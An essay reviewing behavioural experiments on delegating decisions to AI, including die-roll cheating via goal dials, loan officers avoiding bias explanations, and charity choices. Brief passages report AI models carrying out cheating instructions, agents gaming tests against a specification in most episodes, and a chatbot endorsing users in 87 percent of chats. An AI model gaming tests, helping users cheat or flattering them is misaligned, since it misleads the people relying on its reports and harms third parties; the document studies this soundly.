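A director who hands a decision to a machine can spell out what it should do in each case, or she can set a goal such as "recover more money" and leave the rest to the machine. Such a goal is vague, and she may also not know how the machine will pursue it. Either the vagueness or her ignorance could give her an excuse, but in real offices the two usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one she is relying on.

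### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people an opportunity to cheat. Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, for which an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

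In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it, using one of three types of instructions. The second study let 801 people choose whether to use the program or report the rolls themselves. Among those who used it, the results were nearly the same as in the first study.

| Who reported | What the participant specified | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
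| The participant | Each of the ten numbers | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | One of seven settings on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To get all 60 cents by writing rules, a participant had to tell the program to report a 6 when the die showed a 1, a 6 when it showed a 2, and so on. With the other method, she only had to turn a dial to "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating morally easier, because people can get the machine to cheat without telling it how. In *Tempted to cheat*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, compared using the dial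 to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, rather than dictating the lies on the tax form.

The researchers could also see the rolls on the screen, so the dial hid nothing from them. If it gave participants an excuse, they were mostly making that excuse to themselves.

*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the four conditions differ in more than vagueness. Writing rules takes six entries, while setting the dial takes one. The dial has middle settings, which suit people who want to cheat a little. The example data showed ten rolls but only five reports, so participants had to guess the rest. Only the dial came with words describing what the program would aim for.

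The measure of honesty also differs between conditions. Anyone who moved the dial even one notch from "maximize accuracy" counted as cheating. Someone who picked a notch at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14 percent, which is almost exactly the share Köbis and colleagues found. Participants probably did not choose at random, because when Engelmann and colleagues used the same dial and labels, 31 percent went all the way to "maximize profit" and only 11 percent chose accuracy. Köbis and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they analysed the reported numbers instead of the share of honest people. But the fall from 50 to 15 percent probably overstates how much more people cheated with the dial than with the example data.

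### Cheating by explicit rule

Neither vague instructions nor hidden workings can explain why honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent when people wrote rules. A participant who writes a rule to report a 1 as a 6 has specified the lie exactly, and a program that follows six if-then rules has no hidden workings. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop.

One possible cause is distance. Cummings suggested that a machine between a person and the result of her action could act as a moral buffer, and Rahwan similarly compares delegating to sending a drone into a shop to take something. But writing rules also changed when and how often participants had to lie. Someone who reported for herself and wanted all 60 cents had to look at a roll and enter a false number eight times, because only two of the ten rolls were sixes. Someone who wrote rules decided once, in advance. Rule writers may also have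 taken the six boxes to mean that any number was allowed. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

A third study gives some evidence that delegating a report matters more than whether the delegate is a person or a machine. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, for a person and for a language model. According to the participants, about 25 percent of their instructions asked for some cheating, much as with the explicit rules, and they did not request significantly more cheating from the machine than from the person. In another study, on tax, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with 35 percent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. They meant a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a person to declare 85 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

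The written instructions also complicate the argument about vagueness. Anyone could have written "get me as much as you can", yet far fewer people asked for cheating in writing than with the dial. Perhaps it is easier to choose a convenient phrase that somebody else has provided than to write it oneself. The comparison between these studies is only suggestive, though, because the participants who wrote instructions did so for both a person and a machine and also reported some rolls themselves, so they may have thought harder about honesty than people who only set a dial.

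Some instructions were still ambiguous. Independent raters who did not know the intended recipients judged that 40 percent of the instructions asked for cheating, while the writers put the figure at 25 percent. The writers may have judged themselves too kindly, or the raters may have been too suspicious. A language model that classified the same texts came close to the writers' figure.

In the second study, about half the participants used the program whichever interface it had, even though they had seen a demonstration before choosing. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to use it when they could instruct it through example data or a dial, since these made it easier to deny having meant to cheat. So the dial seems to have tempted people who were already using the program, and there is little sign that people delegated to get an excuse. Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators behaved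 differently, but their receivers could punish them.

The older language models in these studies (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out most instructions to cheat fully, whereas human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of them.

### A preview and a different word

The dial was vague, and it also hid what the program would do at each setting. Engelmann and colleagues gave all 788 participants a dial and varied these two features separately.

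Half of the participants saw a preview of ten example rolls and what the program would report for them at the current setting, with both totals. At the far end of the dial, the program reported ten sixes, for a total of 60. One notch from the honest end, it reported a total of 39 against a true 35. These participants could try as many settings as they liked before committing to one. The dial's labels also varied, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" for half of the participants and from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" for the other half.

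The preview did not reduce cheating. On the seven-point dial, where 1 is fully honest, the average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the statistical uncertainty, the preview might have lowered the average by a fifth of a point at most.

The average setting fell from 4.80 with the neutral label "profit" to 3.56 with the moral label "cheating". The most popular setting was the most dishonest one with the neutral labels and the honest one with the moral labels. The average bonus fell from 51 pence to 46. An honest participant earned 35 pence, so the unearned part fell from about 16 pence to 11, or by roughly a third.

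Participants used the preview, trying 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 when there was no preview, and they became better at predicting what the program would report. But those who had chosen the more dishonest settings still tended to underestimate how much the program would inflate their reports. That could be a convenient belief, since people who think the program inflates their reports only a little have less to feel responsible for. However, the program always reported the maximum at the most dishonest setting, so any wrong guess there had to be too low. Engelmann and colleagues also asked for the predictions after participants had made their choice, when people have most reason to justify it.

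This changes how to interpret the original experiment. Köbis and colleagues thought that the dial helped people cheat because it let them avoid specifying how. When participants saw the preview, they could no longer tell themselves that they didn't know what the machine would do, but they cheated as much as before. They could still think of what they were doing as making a profit, which accurately describes the dial setting and is a respectable thing to do in a paid online study.

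Participants' ratings of their own honesty afterwards support this. Those with the neutral labels felt more honest than those with the moral labels, though they had cheated more. They also thought it more permissible to choose a high setting. The preview changed neither rating.

Many of them may not have needed an excuse. If the experimenters provide a dial labeled "maximize profit", a participant may sincerely conclude that the game is about profit. The word "cheating" would then have corrected a misunderstanding about what the experimenters considered wrong. One could test this by showing the dial to people with no bonus at stake and asking how acceptable the highest setting is. If they find it as acceptable as the players do, the players' view is probably sincere. The experiment also changed the labels at both ends of the dial, so "honesty" may have attracted people as much as "cheating"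 put them off.

Twenty percent of participants chose the maximum even when the label was "cheating". Neither remedy is likely to affect people who don't mind what the setting is called.

The evidence for an excuse comes from what people did and how permissible they thought it was. It doesn't show that they felt less responsible. Engelmann and colleagues asked participants whether they felt guilty about the false reports and the bonus, and the ratings were low in every group. Köbis and colleagues found no clear pattern in their many measures of moral emotions.

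### Loan officers who did not ask why

Engelmann's participants could not decline the preview altogether, whereas Chan's could choose whether to find out how an AI had reached its conclusion. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender. Each considered two unemployed applicants who wanted $10,000 for living expenses. An AI system put one applicant's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the recommendation and approve only the safer applicant, or override it and approve both. The loans were real, and participants knew that the lender would act on the answers of randomly chosen participants.

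Some participants earned a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and the others earned a dollar if the borrower repaid. Participants also saw the applicants' race and gender, but did not know whether the AI had used them.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation. In the fullest version, the explanation showed how much each fact about the applicant, including race and gender, had added to the estimated risk. It used SHAP, a technique that averages the effect of adding a fact to the model over every possible order of adding the facts.

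For example, suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk at 40 percent without using her employment history or race. Adding only the fact that she has been out of work raises the estimate to 70 percent, adding only her race raises it to 50, and adding both raises it to 90. Being out of work contributes 30 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 35. Race contributes 10 points if added first and 20 if added second, so its share is 15. The shares add up to the full 50-point increase. A loan officer who opens this explanation learns that 15 points of the applicant's estimated risk came from her race.

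Chan found that participants whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction than those with a fixed bonus, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. That gap was about 10 points when a hint drew attention to fairness.

For comparison, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the plan registered before the study, describes a version that replaced applicants' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. In that version, the gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished. Chan also reports that it faded when the explanation was presented as purely financial. The participants paid on repayment therefore avoided explanations specifically when these could reveal discrimination, which would have made it harder to take the profitable option with a clear conscience.

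They had reason to expect this. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised the estimated risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to approve both loans. This was an increase of about 41 percent, which implies a rise from about 18 percent to about 26 percent. Chan found the same effect after allowing for how accurate people thought the AI was. But about three in four still did not approve both loans, so the hidden fact would have changed only a minority of people's decisions.

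### Other reasons to leave the explanation closed

The 8.8-point increase in avoidance, a rise of 19.5 percent, implies that about 45 percent of participants with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation. On these figures, only about one in six of the participants who skipped it when paid on repayment did so because of that pay scheme. The rest would probably have skipped it anyway.

Some people skip explanations because they don't see how they would be useful. Chan tested this in a second experiment that did not involve fairness. Participants had to predict whether an earlier borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They could pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label.

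Chan used a standard procedure to measure how much participants valued the explanation. They named the highest price they would pay for it, and a random draw then set the actual price. They bought it only if the drawn price was no higher than the one they named, so they gained nothing by overstating or understating its value.

Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. That should have made the explanation more valuable, because they could now use it to tell whether the AI had wrongly marked him down for the gap or had marked him down for something else, in which case the warning still counted. Instead, the price they would pay for it fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when the experimenter walked them through this reasoning. Participants had nothing to feel guilty about here, so their mistake in valuing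 the explanation can't have been an excuse.

People may also leave information hidden to avoid a painful choice. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, a study without AI, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) gave the same people three kinds of decision in which they could leave a payoff hidden. In the first, they divided money between themselves and a charity, and 22.5 percent left the charity's payoff hidden. In the second, they divided money between two charities, with nothing to gain themselves, and 20.4 percent still left a payoff hidden. In the third, one option was better for one charity and made no difference to the other, so there was nothing to weigh up, and 13.5 percent left a payoff hidden. About 41 percent of the people who remained ignorant when their own money was at stake revealed everything in the other two situations,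 as one would expect of someone looking for an excuse.

This matters for Chan's result because the bonus created a dilemma as well as a temptation. A loan officer with a fixed bonus could learn that the AI had penalised an applicant for race and approve both loans without losing money. An officer paid on repayment would have had to choose between her bonus and her sense of fairness, and might have left the explanation unopened to avoid that choice. The phone numbers removed both the dilemma and the need for an excuse, so the control doesn't separate the wish to avoid the choice from the wish for an excuse.

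Fear of looking prejudiced is another possibility. *Bias is not colour blind* (Amsterdam School of Economics, 2025) reports experiments with 3,621 people, in which Hagai Rabinovitch, Linh Vu and Shaul Shalvi told hiring managers that interview scores were biased by gender or race, and how to correct for it. More than half chose not to learn the candidate's gender or race, even though they knew this would make their decision less fair and less accurate. When the bias came from the time of day of the interview, most looked up the time and corrected for it. The managers feared that looking up gender or race would make them seem discriminatory, and job seekers did think worse of managers who looked.

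So people can avoid information about race without profiting from it. But Chan's loan officers could already see the applicants' race, and the explanation told them only whether the AI had used it. Asking whether a machine discriminates is less likely to look prejudiced than asking for a candidate's race. The fear of looking prejudiced would also apply under either pay scheme, so it explains the general reluctance better than it explains the gap between the schemes.

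### Redescribing a fact and avoiding one

Engelmann's participants who had both the preview and the neutral labels knew that the program would report sixes that nobody had rolled. They could not honestly have denied knowing this, but they could have said they were only maximising their profit, because ambiguity lets people who know the facts choose how to describe them.

A loan officer who never opened the explanation could truthfully say she did not know the AI penalised the applicant's race. She may also be describing her actions fairly when she says "I followed the risk assessment". Her excuse depends on not knowing a fact that would make that description sound worse. Telling her that fact would remove the excuse, though she may do the same thing again without it.

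Chan's participants would not have learned what the AI had used from seeing the word "discrimination" on the screen. Similarly, a preview did not stop Engelmann's participants from thinking in terms of profit.

The excuses also differ in how they look to others. Chan let participants pay one cent for each dollar they took from the bonuses of loan officers who had accepted biased recommendations. The penalty was 51 percent higher for officers who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had played a part. Onlookers evidently do not accept ignorance as an excuse when they can see that the person chose it. Penalizing an officer cost participants almost nothing, however, so the penalties are closer to a stated opinion than to evidence that people would give up much money to punish.

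An ambiguous instruction is harder to hold against someone, because it leaves no record that they chose not to know. Rahwan observes that an audit log may show that a user told an AI to "maximize my profit" but not whether the user meant this as an innocent goal or a hint to cheat. If the user had written "if the die shows 1, report 6", the log would leave little doubt that they meant to cheat.

In practice the two excuses can support each other. Köbis and colleagues mention a pricing algorithm for landlords that engaged in unlawful price-fixing, and whose makers advertised that it took every opportunity to raise prices. A landlord who used such a tool could think of the higher rents as good management and avoid finding out whether the tool coordinated prices with his competitors. Telling him about the coordination would remove the second excuse, but he might still call the higher rents good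 management.

Australian officials relied more on how they described the Robodebt scheme. They knew that it averaged people's income, and they presented this as the way the department had always worked. They would have learned nothing new from more transparency about the averaging inside the department.

The two excuses are harder to tell apart when the machine's competence is hidden, which is the case Hüholt and Szech study.

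### Does the hidden fact have to be a moral one?

Engelmann's preview and Chan's explanation were both forms of transparency, but only the explanation seems to have mattered morally. This may be because opacity excuses people only when the hidden fact would make a moral difference.

According to this proposal, the preview failed because it showed participants nothing morally important. Anyone who turns a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" in a die-rolling game can guess that the program will inflate the numbers. The preview only showed by how much, such as whether a 3 would become a 5 or a 6. Chan's explanation, by contrast, could reveal that a judgment seemingly about money involved racial discrimination.

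The proposal would be empty if "changes the moral picture" meant only "changes what people do", but both experiments provide some separate evidence of participants' moral views. Engelmann's participants rated high settings as equally permissible whether or not they had seen the preview, which suggests that the preview did not change the moral picture. Chan's participants paid to punish people who accepted biased recommendations, so they evidently thought that the bias mattered.

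The phone numbers are the best evidence for the proposal. In both versions, participants had the same bonus and the same choice about whether to see the AI's reasoning. The versions differed in whether the explanation could reveal something shameful, and when it couldn't, the bonus no longer put people off. Laziness and confusion should have affected both versions equally.

But the comparison between the two studies is much weaker. In the die game the money came from the researchers, while in the loan experiment an unemployed person stood to lose $10,000. Engelmann showed half of the participants the preview, while most of Chan's participants chose whether to look. Any of these differences could explain why the preview had no effect. People might also cheat in a die game because they see no victim, in which case nothing they learned about the program would have stopped them.

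Köbis and colleagues also ran a supplementary study in which participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one to report for them. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Disclosing how honest an agent has been may therefore not always discourage cheating, and could sometimes help people find the dishonest option. This is compatible with the proposal, which is about when ignorance is useful as an excuse and doesn't imply that everyone needs one.

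One experiment could test the proposal by changing the hidden fact and keeping the rest of the game the same. Participants would set Engelmann's dial with the neutral labels, and a coin toss would decide whether the extra cents came from the research budget or from another participant's pay. Some participants would learn the source before setting the dial, some could find out by pressing a button, and some would have no way to find out. In a parallel version, the hidden fact would be morally irrelevant, such as whether the program inflates the early rolls or the late ones.

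If people choose 5 on average when they know the money comes from the budget, and 3 when they know it comes from another person, then people who don't know and honestly weigh the two possibilities should choose about 4. If they choose 5 instead, not knowing has served as an excuse to cheat by one more notch. People may not average so neatly, so the button provides a second test. The proposal predicts that participants will leave it unpressed more often when it would reveal whose money they are taking than when it would reveal which rolls the program changes. If they avoid both facts equally, the main causes are probably effort and inattention. If those who learn that they are taking another person's pay cheat as much as those who take it from the budget, hiding that fact can hardly have served as an excuse.

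Before the game, people with nothing at stake should rate how wrong each setting is, with and without the hidden fact, so that the researchers know in advance which fact counts as moral. Half of the dials should carry the label "cheating". If the label works by changing how participants describe what they do, it should reduce cheating even among those who know whose money they are taking. If it works by alerting them that somebody might lose, it should have little effect on those who already know this.

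To tell whether people avoid the button to have an excuse or because they dislike hard choices, the experiment would also need participants who divide money between two charities, as in the study by tho Pesch and colleagues. These participants face a dilemma but gain nothing. If they avoid the button as often as people who could profit, profit is not the reason for avoiding it.

### Wording and transparency as remedies

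Changing a label is simple, and in Engelmann's experiment it reduced cheating more than a full preview did, but it would be harder to do outside the laboratory. In the die game, "cheating" was accurate because every setting above the lowest was dishonest. A company that tells a pricing tool to maximise profit may intend nothing illegal, so a label describing every user as a cheat would often be false. Sellers also have little reason to add such a label. In the Max Planck interview, Köbis says that the market tends to reward systems that give users what they ask for, and that helping people bend the rules can increase their satisfaction.

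Köbis proposes limits on vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and law enforcement. Under such a rule, a benefits director who wanted a system to recover more money would have to say which families it should investigate and on what evidence. Honesty was far more common with rules than with the dial, though the two conditions also differed in the number of entries, the choice of words and the available settings. Honesty was still less common than when people reported for themselves. Explicit rules would therefore reduce the problem without solving it, but they would leave a record that is harder to explain away.

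A clearer instruction can also change what the machine does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) studied AI agents whose work had to pass every test and also follow a specification that one of the tests contradicted. When nobody had told them which requirement came first, five of the seven models cheated in 88 percent of the episodes, while two Claude models followed the specification. After the researchers added one sentence that set the priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in all but one the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. A principal who leaves the priority open is therefore relying on how a particular model happens to resolve the conflict, and can be asked why she did not add the sentence.

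People can also do the task themselves instead of delegating it. After trying both in two of the studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves. The researchers recommend that systems always offer this option or make it the default.

Transparency requires more than an optional explanation. Chan's participants were free to open the explanation, and those who could profit from ignoring it were the most likely to leave it closed. An office that pays staff by results and makes explanations optional can claim to be transparent while its staff avoid the facts that matter. The obvious alternative is to show staff the morally important facts automatically. Telling them that an applicant's race raised her estimated risk by 15 points would be more useful than giving them a page on how the model works.

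In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide whether to grant parole to fictional prisoners. Each participant decided in three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation and a picture of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the picture than when they decided alone. The picture brought only a marginal gain over the AI's recommendation on its own, which the researchers had balanced to be fair.

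The study is small, and a random number generator produced the bias shown in the pictures, so they contained no real information about the recommendations. If the pictures improved decisions, they must have done so by reminding people that bias was possible. That would make them closer to Engelmann's label than to Chan's explanation, since they drew attention to the moral side of the decision without adding a fact about it. Nobody has yet tested whether a reminder that can't be switched off would be enough for people who are paid to follow the AI.

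## 2026: rating the machine as competent when it is convenient

When people hand a decision to a machine and can't check its ability, they are free to think well of it. Hüholt and Szech, economists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested whether people think better of an AI when that opinion is useful to them. Their two main experiments, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2026, had 5,639 participants.

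### One mosquito net or seven doses of vitamin A

Participants read about two charities, both among the top choices of the charity evaluator GiveWell. One option was a $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would protect one child with a mosquito net. The other was a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, which would give vitamin A to seven children. The researchers promised to make the donation in the participant's name, and did so for one participant in ten. The decision screen showed a 20-second countdown, and doing nothing counted as choosing the net.

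Many people preferred the net, even though helping seven children may look like the obvious choice. In the second experiment, 65 percent of the Americans and 59 percent of the Germans who made the real choice themselves gave to the malaria charity. Some may have let the clock run out, but in the first experiment, people who chose the net explained that malaria kills more children or that a net lasts for years.

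Before the countdown, participants could delegate the choice, and each was randomly assigned either an AI or another participant as the possible delegate. Those who delegated skipped the decision and would never learn which charity got the money. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, so delegating could only spare them a hard decision and save them a little time.

The instructions did not explain how the AI worked or how good it was. Hüholt and Szech had trained a neural network on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. People who delegated to a person got the choice of one of these participants, picked at random. There was therefore no obvious reason for the AI to choose better than the people it imitated. It might smooth out a few careless choices, but participants did not know enough about it to expect that.

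### Who handed the choice over

In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17 percent delegated when they could delegate to the AI and 6.75 percent when they could delegate to a person. The researchers described the choice to half of the participants as a loss, in which they had to destroy one of two donation vouchers. Hüholt and Szech expected this to increase delegation, especially to the AI, because participants might find it convenient to blame the AI for a bad outcome. But delegation to the AI was about the same in both versions, at 16 percent for the loss and 18 percent for the gift. This is slight evidence against the idea that people wanted something to blame, though destroying a voucher may not feel much worse than withholding a donation.

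In the second experiment, which used representative samples of 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, 27.8 percent delegated to the AI and 18.3 percent to a person. Hüholt and Szech then tested whether people avoided delegating to a person because they didn't want to burden a stranger. In a further sample of 592 Americans, some participants read, in red letters, that the stranger had already chosen and would have to do nothing more. Delegation to a person barely changed (11.6 percent with the notice and 11 percent without), while 18.6 percent delegated to the AI.

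Indifference about which charity won is unlikely to explain most of the delegation, though it may explain some. In the second experiment, 41 percent of those who found the choice very difficult delegated, compared with 17 percent of those who found it very easy.

The second experiment also varied whether the choice was real. Half of the participants only imagined it. They said whether they would delegate, knowing that no donation would follow, and never had to name a charity.

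| Delegate on offer | Stakes | Share who delegated | Average rating of AI's moral ability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Real | 29.7% | 2.81 |
| AI | Hypothetical | 25.9% | 2.63 |
| Another participant | Real | 15.9% | 2.47 |
| Another participant | Hypothetical | 20.7% | 2.47 |

Real stakes made people more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the share who did so was about 13 percent lower when the choice was hypothetical. The paper reports that delegation to AI was 40 percent less likely in the hypothetical version, which overstates the change because the 40 percent figure compares the shift for the AI with the opposite shift for a person.

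Hüholt and Szech had not expected delegation to people to fall. They suggest that participants felt that if a human was going to decide, they should do it themselves, whereas an AI seemed a different way of deciding. Someone who wanted to avoid the decision in a way she could defend would behave like this, because it is hard to justify letting a random stranger choose for her. But so would someone who sincerely thinks that an AI chooses better than a random stranger, and who takes this more seriously when real children are affected. The ratings in the last column of the table are more useful for distinguishing these explanations.

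### Why the random groups matter

After the decision, participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that an AI could choose between the two donations better than they could, that they had full confidence in an AI's decision in such a situation, and that AI can make good moral decisions. All participants rated AI, including those who could delegate only to a person.

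Random assignment should have given the groups similar opinions of AI beforehand. Participants who could hand a real decision to an AI could benefit from believing that AI is good at such decisions. Those who only imagined the choice had less to gain from that belief, and those who could delegate only to a person had nothing to gain. The first group rated AI highest, the second lower, and the third lowest.

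Real stakes did not raise people's opinion of AI in the groups with a human delegate. This also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that real stakes just made people more attentive or more positive in general.

The difference between people who delegated and people who didn't was far larger. Among participants who could delegate to a person, those who did so rated AI 0.35 points higher than those who kept the decision. Among participants who could delegate to the AI, the gap was 0.73 points wider, and the delegators' average rating was about 3.5.

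This is much weaker evidence of a self-serving belief, because these people chose for themselves whether to delegate. Those who already thought highly of AI would have been the most likely to let it choose. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which covered grammar, travel and questions about images, people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to delegate to it. Hüholt and Szech recognise the problem and base their main test on the assigned groups.

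The ratings of responsibility have the same weakness. People who delegated to a person rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower than people who kept the decision, and with the AI the gap was 1 point. Hüholt and Szech take this as a sign that delegating to an AI is a more effective way of shifting responsibility. But delegators rated their responsibility nearly the same in both cases, at about 3.1 with the AI and 3.2 with a person. Most of the extra gap comes from people who decided for themselves, whose ratings were about 4.1 if they had turned down an AI and 4.0 if they had turned down a person.

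### How much weight the ratings can bear

The difference between 2.81 and 2.63 is small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the real decision would have the higher opinion of AI about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The small average difference could come from a larger change in fewer people. If only the 30 percent who delegated had raised their opinion, they would have raised it by about 0.6 points on average. The experiment can't show whether that happened.

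All four averages are below 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant leaned towards disagreeing that AI can make good moral decisions, even with a real choice and an AI on offer. Most people in that group made the decision themselves. Real stakes made people a little less sceptical.

With nothing at stake, participants who imagined delegating to an AI rated it 0.16 points higher than those who imagined delegating to a person did. That is about half of the difference between the two groups with real stakes. An imagined burden may be enough to make people want a justification, or offering an AI as a delegate may suggest to participants that someone considers it fit for the job.

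That second possibility is also a problem for the main comparison. Participants in the real version learned that a university was about to let an AI decide where actual donations went, which is some reason to think that the AI was competent, while in the hypothetical version no AI was going to decide anything. The two groups differed in what they could infer about the AI as well as in how much responsibility they had. The groups with a human delegate can't settle this, because nobody told them that an AI would decide anything.

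The versions also differed in other ways. The real one told participants to decide carefully because their choices could have real consequences. Those who kept the decision had to choose a charity under time pressure before they rated the AI. Some may have found the choice hard and sincerely thought that a computer would do better.

The individual ratings also only partly fit an explanation based on self-serving belief. The belief most useful to a delegator is that the AI would choose between these two donations better than she would. With all groups pooled, however, real stakes changed that rating the least and the rating of AI's moral decisions in general the most. This could be because a vague belief is easier to inflate than a specific one, just as Haisley and Weber's dictators found it easier to be optimistic about unknown odds, but Hüholt and Szech did not test that.

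Participants also rated whether an AI can have feelings such as compassion and guilt, and whether it can think and plan. With an AI as the delegate, real stakes raised the rating for feelings from 1.70 to 1.83, while the rating for thinking stayed about the same. Hüholt and Szech point out that feelings are what people usually find missing in machines that make moral decisions, so a convenient belief would be most useful there. The change is tiny, though, and the rating for AI's feelings also rose by 0.06 with a human delegate.

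Because people rated the AI after making their decision, a better opinion of it may have led them to delegate, or they may have adopted that opinion afterwards to feel comfortable with their choice. Either would be self-serving, but only the first would explain why people delegate. The preference for an AI over a person appeared in all three samples, but the evidence for the change in opinion comes only from the second experiment.

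Finally, nobody made money by thinking well of the AI, whereas in the dictator games a convenient belief let people keep money that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Here it let them avoid choosing between two good causes, and a child benefited either way. Danaher might consider this a harmless use of a machine. The experiment shows at most that people adjust their opinion of AI for the sake of relief. It gives no direct evidence that they would do so to profit at someone's expense, though their motive would then be even stronger.

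### A sincere belief that the machine is better

In the first experiment, Hüholt and Szech asked delegators to explain their choice in their own words. Forty-four percent of those who delegated to the AI (about 30 of 68) wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 4 percent of those who delegated to a person (1 of 27). Nineteen percent of those who chose the AI and 44 percent of those who chose a person wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility.

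Hüholt and Szech think people were treating the AI as a kind of magic wizard, since they knew nothing about how it decided. On this reading, an AI is a good excuse because people can give a respectable reason for using it and needn't admit to avoiding the choice. But people who sincerely trusted the AI would have written the same thing.

The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. In the first experiment, where delegators wrote down their reasons, the odds of giving "a better decision" as a reason were about 20 times as high with the AI as with a person. In the second, where they ticked reasons on a list, the odds were only about 1.7 times as high when the choice was real. People who hand a decision to a stranger will evidently give a flattering reason if it is offered. Delegators were also more likely to tick the wish to hand over responsibility when the choice was hypothetical.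 Hüholt and Szech suggest that people admit this motive more easily when nothing is at stake.

Later work shows that many people do think highly of AI when they have no decision to hand over. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. They rated the AI 0.98 standard deviations more rational than the human adviser and 0.92 more trustworthy.

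These are large differences, and participants in this experiment didn't need to think the AI competent to get out of choosing. The differences don't seem to come from better recommendations either. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged about £37 and the human advisers' £36. But the AI wrote eight times as many words, gave more facts and reasons, and endorsed what the participant was doing in 87 percent of chats, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Some of the AI's high ratings may therefore reflect its agreeableness.

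Whether or not this opinion was convenient, it did not appear to change how much people gave. The average donation was £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. People can apparently think an AI is wise without treating that as permission to keep more money.

A high opinion of AI is therefore not necessarily an excuse. Hüholt and Szech accept that people may now sincerely trust an AI more than they trust the average person. They first submitted their paper in December 2024, and chatbots have improved a lot since, so sincere preference may explain more of the delegation today than it did then.

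### Whether an AI can carry the blame

A person could also use an AI as an excuse without thinking it competent, if she believed it could take on some of the responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), argue that many people believe this. In their dictator game, participants divided $10 with a recipient and could involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 percent did it anyway, and they gave significantly less.

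Passing on a code requires no moral judgment, so these participants had no reason to exaggerate the AI's moral ability. Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control version in which an ordinary computer program did the same job under the same rules, to separate the effect of an apparently responsible agent from the effect of distance from the recipient.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from the others to begin with. But the known difference makes the result more striking, because people with a generous disposition, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation is that these people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. Those who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it, but the direction of causation is again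 unclear, because someone who has just let ChatGPT handle the transfer has a motive to say that it was partly responsible.

Other people do not seem especially willing to shift responsibility onto an AI. Evaluators in the experiment by Leib and colleagues gave an AI adviser slightly less responsibility than a human one, after both generous and selfish choices. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, participants put more responsibility on an employee who worked with an AI than on one who worked with a colleague. These results are compatible with those of Tontrup and Sprigman, who compared an AI with a plain program rather than a person. Someone could consistently think that an AI carries more responsibility than a spreadsheet and less than a colleague.

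A newer experiment found the opposite effect on generosity. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), a German research centre's report on a conference talk, describes how Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis had people play a dictator game and three games about cooperation. Participants either played for themselves or instructed an AI agent in much the same ways as in the die-rolling experiments. In the first results, people who delegated made more generous choices in the dictator game but cooperated less in the other three. In every game, they were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money.

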